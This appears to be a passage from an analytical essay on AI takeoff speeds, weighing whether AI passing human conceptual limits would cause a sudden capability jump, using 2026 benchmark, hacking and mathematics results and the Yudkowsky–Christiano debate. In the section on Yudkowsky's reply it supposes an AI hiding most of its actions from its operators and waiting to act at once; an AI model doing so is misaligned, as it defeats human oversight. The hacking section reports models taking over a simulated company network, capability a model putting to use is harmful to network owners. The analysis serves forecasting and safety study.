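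Large gains in learning efficiency may remain, because children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the language that GPT-3 needed. But children also inherit brains that evolution shaped over a very long time, and if there is a secret to their efficiency, people might be able to understand it.

The weakest part of this mechanism is the assumption that an idea can't be used until someone or something understands it. Training efficiency is easy to measure on small models, so a search program like AlphaEvolve could find part of the improvement by trial and error, and engineers could use it without knowing why it worked. If so, people would probably get the improvement in parts, even if they couldn't understand the idea behind it.

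### A cascade of concepts

New concepts can make other discoveries easier. After Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements in his periodic table, chemists knew roughly where to look for undiscovered ones. A machine that got past a human limit might find one new concept, use it to find others, and use those to find more.

Let k be the average number of further concepts that each new concept leads to. Starting from one concept, the total is

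1 + k + k<sup>2</sup> + k<sup>3</sup> + …

If k is less than 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − k). The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. When k reaches 1, the total has no limit. A small, smooth rise in k can therefore greatly increase the total.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. As the team pulled out a control rod a little at a time, the number of neutrons rose and levelled off, until k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron led to, reached 1.0006. The number then doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to behave similarly, either getting stuck without outside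 help or taking off, with little in between.

The delay matters just as much for concepts. If k is 1.1, the number of new concepts per round doubles about every seven rounds. That takes a week if each round takes a day, but more than three and a half years if each round takes six months because every concept has to go into a newly trained model. A cascade could therefore be quick in mathematics, where a proof checker may need only minutes, and slow almost everywhere else.

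The cascade also stops if k falls. This may happen because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each new concept gives them a better tool but the next problem is harder. Yudkowsky describes an extreme case in which results grow only with the logarithm of effort. With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of effort produce 3 units of improvement. Adding those 3 units to the effort raises the result to about 3.001, so the feedback adds almost nothing.

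AI Impacts objects that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else. It also notes that each step in a cascade would be only slightly faster than the one before, so a cascade is not strictly a jump.

### A new kind of AI

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argued that a sudden change will come from a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet. He thinks the human brain relies on a fairly simple learning method and that somebody will eventually find an equivalent for computers. In this version of the missing-piece mechanism, the missing piece is the learning method.

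Byrnes's argument depends on the difference between imitating people and working things out. A language model can be useful long before it is very intelligent, because it learned from the writing of intelligent people. A system that has to work everything out for itself produces little that anyone wants as long as its learning method is slightly wrong, so most people ignore it. Byrnes expects that once such a system does anything impressive, it will need very little further research to reach superintelligence, and that the transition will take two years at most. Such a system would also be a good candidate for thinking in nonhuman ways, since it would not have learned human ones from text.

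AlphaGo Zero gives this some support, because its quick rise shows that a learner that doesn't imitate people doesn't have to slow down at human level. But it learned a game with exact rules, after researchers had spent decades writing Go programs, so it is weak evidence about how much work it would take to turn a poor general learner into an excellent one.

A related argument is that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple and valuable things, but large jumps in progress have been rare. Byrnes would need a reason to think intelligence differs from other simple inventions.

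Events since 2025 have also weakened one of Byrnes's reasons for expecting a new kind of AI. The system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis was a language model, and reinforcement learning has already taken such models beyond pure imitation. Byrnes could still be right that a better learning method exists. But the more language models improve before a new kind of AI arrives, the smaller its jump beyond the best existing systems will be.

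### From apes to humans

The best-known evidence that minds can improve abruptly comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only a few million years ago, and their brains have the same main parts, but only humans have landed on the Moon. If a modest change to a brain can make that much difference, perhaps a modest change to an AI can too.

Yudkowsky uses this history mainly to argue that minds did not become steeply harder to improve as they got better. By his dates, evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to reach *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times harder than the last, the second step should have taken much longer than the first. He accepts that the dates alone prove little, because the two steps may not have been equally large.

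Yudkowsky's argument from brain size is more interesting. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation had allowed it to do the same thinking with 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, the brain would have shrunk to save energy. Instead it grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that better mental "algorithms" made additional brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, when lighting becomes more efficient, people sometimes buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

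He also uses a result from genetics. A mutation that gives its bearers an advantage of s has roughly a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population of N, and takes about 2 ln N / s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes 8,750 generations. If improvements to the brain had brought rapidly shrinking benefits, evolution would have almost stopped making them.

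This is reasonable evidence against the claim that each improvement in intelligence takes exponentially more work than the last, so it supports the case for a cascade. That case is stronger for AI because an AI might help to design its successor, whereas evolution could not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to design *Homo sapiens*. The evidence gives less support to the idea of one decisive last piece. In a remark quoted in *Missing gear for intelligence*, Yudkowsky himself says that evolution could not literally have added a missing gear, because that would imply an otherwise finished machine built around the gap. Engineers can build a machine that doesn't work until the last part is added, but evolution could not have produced humans this way because each of their ancestors had to be a working animal.

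### Was evolution trying to produce scientists?

Paul Christiano gave the most influential reply in a 2018 essay, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. He argues that the evolution of chimpanzees was "not primarily selecting for making and using technology", or for science or passing on culture. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but there was little selection pressure for them. Natural selection does not favor a change because it would help distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, even if the group gains a great deal.

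AI developers, by contrast, try from the start to make their systems useful. Christiano thinks they will find simple improvements early, while the improvements are still small, and usefulness will rise fairly smoothly. Similarly, runners who have never trained may improve abruptly when they start, but a champion is unlikely to. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

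*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that evolution moves only in small steps. If small steps led to a large rise in intelligence, there must be "cliffs" among possible minds, where a small change makes a mind much more intelligent, and AI developers might reach one too. A commenter replies that evolution may have begun to favour general intelligence only recently, and then improved it quickly but continuously. The fossil and archaeological record fits both accounts, because it preserves skulls and tools but not abilities.

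A better objection is that developers can't measure general intelligence directly, so they train systems on tasks they can score and hope that the skills carry over. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* suggests that training could therefore neglect important abilities, as evolution did. Progress might be smooth on the tasks developers measure and abrupt on abilities they had not thought to measure. Christiano's argument is strongest for abilities that are already valuable and easy to test, such as programming.

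### Brains or culture?

Human brains have changed little in the past 40,000 years, yet people invented almost all their technology during that time. Nobody could build a rocket alone, starting from nothing. Much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees may therefore come from the ability to share knowledge and add to it, rather than the power of a single brain.

Culture may also have a threshold, since a small improvement in learning could have let knowledge start to build up faster than people lost it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes experiments by Lewis and Laland which suggest that culture becomes much more useful as copying becomes more accurate. In the post's example, raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the average number of learners it passes through before somebody gets it wrong.

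If this explains human success, AI may not have a similar jump ahead of it. A language model is trained on much of what people have written, so it already has the main benefit of culture. But AI systems can share knowledge more completely than people can, because engineers can copy them. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold for sharing knowledge. He admits that the first 1% could have brought most of the benefit, but the printing press brought large gains long after people learned to write. He is "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past".

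AI Impacts finds the comparison with apes weak because evolution was not selecting for the things humans are now good at, and human success may come from groups rather than individuals. It also doubts the version of the argument that relies on brain size, because if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it, and no large gain would remain at the human level. It leaves the question open, and says the argument would be more convincing if individual humans proved radically better than apes at something evolution had been selecting for.

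That judgment seems about right. Human evolution shows that a fairly small change in design can eventually have enormous effects. But it is a single case, it took millions of years, and nobody knows how much of the effect came from brains and how much from culture.

Conceptual limits would make the comparison more worrying, because Christiano's reply assumes that developers will find simple improvements soon after they become useful. People sometimes fail to do this even when nothing prevents them. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes how many AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critical book about an early type, in 1969. Researchers eventually corrected that mistake, but thinking harder would not help if an improvement depended on an idea that people could not form. A powerful improvement might then go unused until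 a machine or an automated search found it. Nobody has yet given a good reason to believe that such an improvement exists.

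## Have AI capabilities jumped so far, and did crossing a human limit cause it?

The surprising AI results of 2026 could be either a capability jump or fast growth that few people had followed closely. Trends in other technologies give some idea of how often jumps happen.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts found that sudden jumps equal to more than about ten years of progress at the earlier rate are rare on measures that people care about. Its first survey verified around five and identified several other likely cases. AI Impacts didn't count the first appearance of anything new. A new brand of scooter goes from zero units to one on its first day of production, which this method would treat as infinitely many years of progress, even though the total number of scooters barely changes. The number of famous theorems proved by AI also started at zero, so a better measure is the total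 number of theorems proved, with or without AI.

In 2020 the group published a fuller count, covering nearly 40 trends. They found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate all at once. About a third of the trends had at least one jump that large, and about half had a jump of at least ten years' progress if doubtful cases count. These shares are probably much too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose many of the trends for seeming likely to contain a jump.

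AI's history before language models includes one modest jump. In 2007, the ratings of chess programs moved ahead of their trend by a little over five years of progress. Some people also regard AlphaZero as a jump in the ability to play several games with one system, but AI Impacts had not established whether anyone had put much effort into that before.

### Broad measures of AI

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, up from the previous high of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the five-point gain equals a little over four months of progress, and a jump of ten years' progress would be about 140 points.

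Fable 5.2 beat the trend, but some of its five-point gain over GPT-6 Astra was expected because time had passed since that model came out. About a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied the record. If one company had found an idea that nobody else could think of, its rival would probably not have caught up so quickly.

The index is also too imprecise for a gap of five points to mean much. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, three fewer than the later newsletter did. The model scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, a difference equal to about five months of the overall trend. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none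 met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A deeper problem, which Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, like the degrees on a thermometer. Raising a test score from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the mistakes, but the same ten-point rise from 85% to 95% removes two-thirds. Converting points into years of progress helps only partly, because the result still depends on how one extends the old trend.

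METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. At this rate, a jump equal to a year of progress would mean a model that reached 270 hours when the trend predicted 27.

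Progress has sped up, though. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was a doubling every seven months. Two years at the newer rate bring 6.7 doublings, which would have taken almost four years at the older rate. A forecaster who kept using the older rate would have underestimated progress by nearly two years, even if no single model had made a sudden jump.

Progress may have sped up again since late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data, estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (as summarised by Mowshowitz, 2026, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate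 properly.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models can argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and otherwise improved at their old pace. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the jump looks like part of a general acceleration. A company that released only every third model would make steady progress look like a series of jumps.

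The estimate surprised many people who follow AI closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But a wrong forecast is weak evidence of a jump, because the forecaster may have misjudged the trend. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in a public document.

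### Hacking

The breaks are sharper on some narrow skills. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

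People have reported many more software flaws this year. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a METR note from August 2026, counts them for several widely used programs. OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. The note confirms that AI discovered 18 of the 39. cURL, a tool for transferring data, had 9 in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026.

Better models are only one possible reason for the increase. People also spent far more on looking for flaws, and Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million worth of Mythos use for finding and fixing them. The number of disclosed flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10%. Attacks can come months or years after a disclosure, so that gap may not last.

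The starkest result comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The newer models had some help, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, no model had beaten the institute's much smaller and weaker test network until Mythos Preview did in April.

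### Mathematics

The best evidence for a jump comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. AI systems and people, mostly working together or with AI in the lead, resolved 32 in the previous six months. That is more than the total from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

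An older estimate also suggests a break equal to several decades of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of the notable conjectures open at any time would be settled within a century. At that rate, people would settle about 0.35% of them in six months and would need about 56 years to settle 32%. The 56 years are only a rough guide, because the lists differ and Wikipedia covers some conjectures better than others.

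The number of important problems solved depends on how importance is ranked. Counting how often papers mention a problem favors famous problems and fields where many people work, whether or not the problems are important. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has language models compare problems in pairs and judge which matters more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release alone included apparent proofs for 90 of those 500. Under either ranking, a large share of well-known problems was apparently solved.

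Counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many candidates, are also a minority of the results. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in OpenAI's release, also about a fifth.

The exponent of matrix multiplication shows how large a break from the trend can be on a single measure, and how hard that break is to quantify. The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. According to the METR note, the record fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, and then only to 2.371339 by 2024. The note concluded in August that there was "no sign of acceleration". In October OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. The *OpenAI Math Collection*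 (2026) lists it among dozens of other results in computer science.

That improvement would have taken about 990 years at the average rate since 1990, or about 15 years at the average rate since 1969. Either way, it counts as a large break by AI Impacts' standard. But the break is in what people know about multiplying matrices, and the model that caused it may have been only somewhat better than one that narrowly failed.

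### Did mathematical ability itself jump?

Models became good at mathematics in stages. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024 and that systems were solving problems meant for top experts by the end of 2025. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) similarly writes that AI could not reliably add two numbers three years earlier, reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and was now settling major open questions by itself.

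Several different systems also solved the open problems over several months. Most of the early results were on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left thousands that vary widely in difficulty. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that in January a team led by Google DeepMind tried 700 of them, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team solved 9 out of 353, or 2.5%. OpenAI's model found its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture the same month, and in August OpenAI announced ten more results from its unreleased model Astra.

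By August, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 open problems in Epoch's benchmark, mostly the less interesting ones, according to a comment at Understanding AI. By October, OpenAI's model had at least partly solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. These success rates don't form a trend, because the problems and the effort differed each time, and Leech and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI announcement with a rate of 45%. But models were still failing at most of the open problems people gave them, even after the October results had astonished mathematicians.

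Progress has fallen far short of what some people expected. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that at least a million conjectures would be proved and almost all current questions settled by the end of the year. The METR note calls this an extreme view.

The number of problems solved each year also depends on how many good open problems are available. Tao (2026) argues that mathematicians are using these up faster than they can replace them. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of π, but solving most such problems teaches nobody anything. Famous problems had piled up for decades, and a tool that could solve some of them would clear part of that backlog quickly. The yearly count could then fall even while the tool kept improving.

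### How smooth progress can look sudden

An attempt at a proof or a network takeover either succeeds or fails. As with the long chains of ideas described earlier, a small improvement at each step can greatly change the result.

Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the proof. One attempt then succeeds with probability p<sup>100</sup>. If a proof checker can pick out a correct attempt, the model needs only one success among many attempts.

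| Chance of getting each step right | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 93% | 0.07% | 7% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 45% |
| 97% | 5% | 99% |
| 99% | 37% | Almost 100% |

As its accuracy at each step rises from 90% to 97%, the model goes from almost never proving the theorem to almost always proving it. Someone who looked only at the finished proofs would see a jump, although accuracy at each step had risen by only seven percentage points, perhaps over several models.

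The same calculation helps explain why AI could solve many problems at about the same time. With 100 attempts, a model that gets 95% of steps right has an even chance of proving a theorem that needs about 97 steps. If it halves its error rate to 2.5%, it has an even chance at about 197 steps. That one improvement brings every theorem between those two lengths within reach. The calculation also fits METR's steady curve, because if the error rate halved at regular intervals, the length of task a model can finish would double at regular intervals.

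Suppose an attack on the test network takes 30 steps. Raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a complete takeover from 4% to 74%. A model with the 90% rate has about a two in three chance of failing ten attempts in a row, so a record of no successes in a few runs doesn't mean that it was far from succeeding. All-or-nothing scoring can explain why a change was hard to see coming, but the consequences for a company whose network is taken over may still be sudden.

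A model can notice a mistake and go back, which makes long proofs easier than the table suggests. But some theorems depend on one decisive idea rather than a hundred routine steps, and a model that lacked the idea would fail however careful it was. Partial credit could distinguish these cases. Reliability would be the likelier explanation if older models had been getting steadily further on the same problems. The missing piece discussed in the previous section would be likelier if they had all stopped at the same point until one model got past it.

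### More spending and more attempts

Spending explains less than one might expect, at least for individual results. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's figure of roughly $2,000 in total for the ten solutions, at an earlier model's prices. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 for each of the October results. If the failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem it made progress on. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is an exception, because it did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computing.

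Attempts are cheap enough that people can try thousands of problems, and people also learned to use the models better. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they described a problem as unsolved, so they presented problems as easier than they were. Price also used a fresh copy of the chatbot to check each solution, and repeated the process until one seemed to work. Early in 2026, hobbyists and students using public models in this way produced most of the new results on Erdős problems. Some of the ability therefore existed before anyone knew how to elicit it, which would make the later rise in solved problems look more abrupt than the improvement in the models.

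### Better training, with a verifier

The pattern across fields points to training with a verifier. Epoch AI looked for changes of pace on several measures, and the three that had accelerated were mostly about programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise thinks some of the recent speedup happened because progress had become easier, and gives reinforcement learning as his example.

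Models have improved less where the work needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If AI had suddenly passed a general limit on human thought, we would expect it to have improved at philosophy as well as programming.

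Human judges might fail to recognise a good idea that is beyond human understanding. But this isn't needed to explain why METR's staff rejected the designs, and the models that fell short in Epoch's office were doing ordinary work.

However, a verifier is not enough by itself. The METR note also tracked seven optimisation problems with exact scores, including the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and in August it found no clear acceleration on any of them. Language models had contributed five improvements to the training contest, but these were a fairly small share of the total progress. The note suggests that AI companies may be keeping their best methods secret, or that some kinds of problem suit language models better than others. METR had expected a significant acceleration and calls the result a puzzle.

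### Ideas that people could not have had

The mathematical results give little support to the idea that AI capabilities jumped by reaching concepts that people can't. For Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He was stunned to find it in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". The model had applied a human idea to problems where nobody had thought to use it.

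The unit distance result is similar. OpenAI's model applied tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully used on the problem before. Four mathematicians then learned from the result and used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. An expert could follow even the new construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

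These cases do suggest that AI has got past a resource limit. Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse, while a language model has read about nearly everyone's tricks.

But breadth alone can't explain the timing. Language models had already read most of the mathematical literature in 2023, when they still made mistakes in simple arithmetic. Between then and 2026, they improved mainly in how long they could reason without going wrong and how well they could check their own attempts. As mistakes became rarer, knowledge the models had held for years became useful across many problems within a few months. On this account, getting past a human limit made the rise in solved problems larger, while a fairly steady improvement in reliability determined when it came.

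## Why is escaping human limits not enough to make a sudden jump the main scenario?

Escaping a human limit would satisfy only the first two steps of the five-step argument. A sudden jump also requires that what lies beyond the limit be useful (step 3), that the machine reach it abruptly (step 4), and that no other bottleneck cancel the gain (step 5). Each of these conditions can fail for ordinary reasons. AI could also advance very quickly using only ideas that people could have had.

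### Would ideas beyond human reach be useful?

An idea can be beyond human reach and have no practical value. Engineers built sonar without knowing what echolocation feels like to a bat.

Some useful goals also have limits that no idea could overcome. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, notes that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game if its opponent had too large an advantage, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Weather is chaotic, which means that small measurement errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only 20 days. Extending it by a year would require measurements about 10<sup>55</sup> times more accurate.

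Step 3 could still be true, because people can judge usefulness only by the needs they already know about. Nobody in 1800 would have asked for quantum mechanics, but transistors and lasers depend on it. An idea that people could never form might be just as valuable, and they couldn't estimate its value beforehand. The useful AI results so far came mostly from ideas people already had, so there is no track record for ideas they couldn't form. A deep idea can also take decades to become useful. Physicists had the theory of quantum mechanics by the mid-1920s, and the first transistor came in 1947.

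### Human limits are uneven

Machines have passed people at different tasks at very different times, so "human limits" are not a single line that a machine crosses on a particular day. Calculators were better at arithmetic long before a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and computers took almost two more decades to beat the best players at Go. In 2026 language models helped prove famous theorems but did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

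Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that this pattern is likely to last. They expect AI to be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and to combine brilliant insights with mistakes few people would make, even within one field. They describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and think any way of reducing this to one number is arbitrary. Humans are uneven too, and easily learn to speak but find abstract logic hard.

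A single large jump is less likely if AI passes people in different abilities at different times. Suppose useful work draws equally on 20 abilities, and AI passes people in one of them every six months. The whole process takes ten years, and each crossing is a twentieth of it. A jump could still happen in work that needs all 20 abilities at once, because the others might not be useful until AI has the last one. If intelligence has no single scale, anyone who says that AI "jumped" has to say on which measure.

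### Christiano's argument from slightly weaker systems

Paul Christiano gave the best-known general argument against a jump in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would already have changed the world a great deal by the time the more capable one arrived.

Christiano's testable prediction is that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. So Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be faster than any growth in economic history, and he expects growth to accelerate further afterwards.

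Christiano's argument also applies to ideas beyond human reach. If one machine can form a concept that no person can, a slightly weaker machine might form it less reliably or use it only in simple cases. Developers would notice that the weaker machine did unusually well on some tasks and would invest in whatever caused this. However, the argument is weaker here than for ordinary inventions, because people could not have built a rough version of the idea, so the early versions would have to come from machines.

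### Yudkowsky's reply

In a written exchange with Christiano about the essay's main claims in September 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that a powerful system nearly always has a slightly weaker predecessor, but denied that the predecessor must have nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced hardly any power. Likewise, a system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs does not have to perform 95% as well as one with all 20. In his view, AlphaGo added fairly little to earlier AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go. He also asked which cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions.

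Yudkowsky adds that the world outside the AI can also have thresholds. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when most of the delay comes from approval. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have a reason to wait until it could hide all of them, and might then act at once. Economic output could therefore stay on its old trend until very late, even if the technology had improved steadily.

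Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. The mediocre version would already speed up research, so the great version would start from a higher level and be less of a jump.

Yudkowsky's examples show that effects can be sudden even when abilities are not. This matters a great deal for safety, but step 4 is about the abilities themselves. AlphaGo is his best example because playing strength itself broke from its earlier trend. Bitcoin is a poor one because hardly anyone had been trying to build a cryptocurrency, whereas many companies now compete to improve AI. Events since 2021 fit Christiano's reply fairly well. METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic while people still did part of the work. But Yudkowsky could accept that too, because his view allows almost any course of events before the final threshold, which makes it hard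 to test in advance.

### Amdahl's law

Even if a machine suddenly gained a powerful idea, other parts of its work might hold it back. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time. If a share f of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes s times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

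Suppose a research project takes five years, four spent thinking, designing and analysing, and one spent waiting for cells to grow, which can't be sped up. If the thinking goes ten times faster, the project takes 1.4 years, a speedup of about 3.6. If the thinking goes a hundred times faster, the speedup is about 4.8. Even if unlimited insight cut the thinking time to zero, the project would still take a year, so it can never go more than five times faster.

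The overall speedup depends heavily on the share of the work that can't go faster. If that share is half, the speedup is at most twofold, and if it is only 1%, at most a hundredfold. The share may be tiny in formal mathematics, which has proof checkers, and large in medicine, which needs drug trials. An idea beyond human reach could therefore have sudden effects in one field and slow ones in another.

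### Ideas still have to be tested

If AI makes ideas easy to generate, testing them becomes the slow part of research. For example, a laboratory that can test only five ideas a month gains little if AI raises its supply from 50 ideas a month to 5,000, unless the AI can also identify the five most promising ones.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that every simulation and model call also uses money, time and energy, so an AI scientist has to decide which ideas deserve attention before any of them reaches a laboratory. That choice should depend on how plausible an idea is, what resources it would need and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. When Google's Co-Scientist system produced and ranked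 biomedical hypotheses, human experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory.

### Better ideas can save experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of the work stays the same size, but a better idea might shrink it. Suppose one of 1,000 chemicals in a mixture causes a reaction, and each test takes a month. Testing the chemicals one at a time could take 999 tests, or 83 years. It would take only ten months to test half of them together, then half of whichever group contains the cause, and so on.

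No mind, however intelligent, could guarantee identifying one chemical among 1,000 in fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine results have only 512 possible patterns. Insight can remove wasted experiments, but it can't supply the information that the necessary ones provide. A mind could need fewer tests if existing data already ruled out most of the chemicals.

Protein structure prediction is the best real example of ideas replacing experiments. According to *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), finding one structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000. The AlphaFold database now offers 200 million predicted structures for free. At $100,000 each, measuring them all would have cost $20 trillion. But the predictions are not always as good as measurements, and few other fields have as much reliable data as AlphaFold learned from.

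Even where experiments remain the slowest part of research, better reasoning can make each one more productive. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can compare hypotheses with far more earlier results than any one scientist could, and so design a better next experiment. A laboratory that tests five hypotheses a month, of which one in ten is right, makes one discovery every two months on average. If AI raised the share of correct hypotheses to one in two, the same laboratory would make five discoveries in that time. Bottlenecks therefore limit the gain from a new idea without cancelling it, and nobody can calculate that limit just from how long experiments take now.

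### AI research needs computing power

The most important case for step 5 is research on AI itself, where most experiments are training runs on computer chips. Researchers find out which ideas are better by trying them, and every trial needs chips. This weakens the argument that a machine with better ideas could cause a jump by improving AI without new chips.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt to describe how labour and computing power combine:

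software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Labour here includes the work of people and AI systems. In the formula, ten times as much labour and ten times as many chips give ten times the progress, but ten times the labour with the same number of chips gives only about 3.5 times. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI had made researchers twelve times as productive. With no extra chips, the formula would give about 3.9 times the progress. METR's estimate was about two times.

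The comparison is weak evidence for the formula because the staff reports may be too optimistic. But it fits O'Shei's argument that engineers who write and debug code faster still have to wait for computers to test it. Anthropic's computing power was probably growing too. METR attributed about 80% of the company's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues the share falls below half after allowing for the extra chips a company would buy to keep its faster researchers busy.

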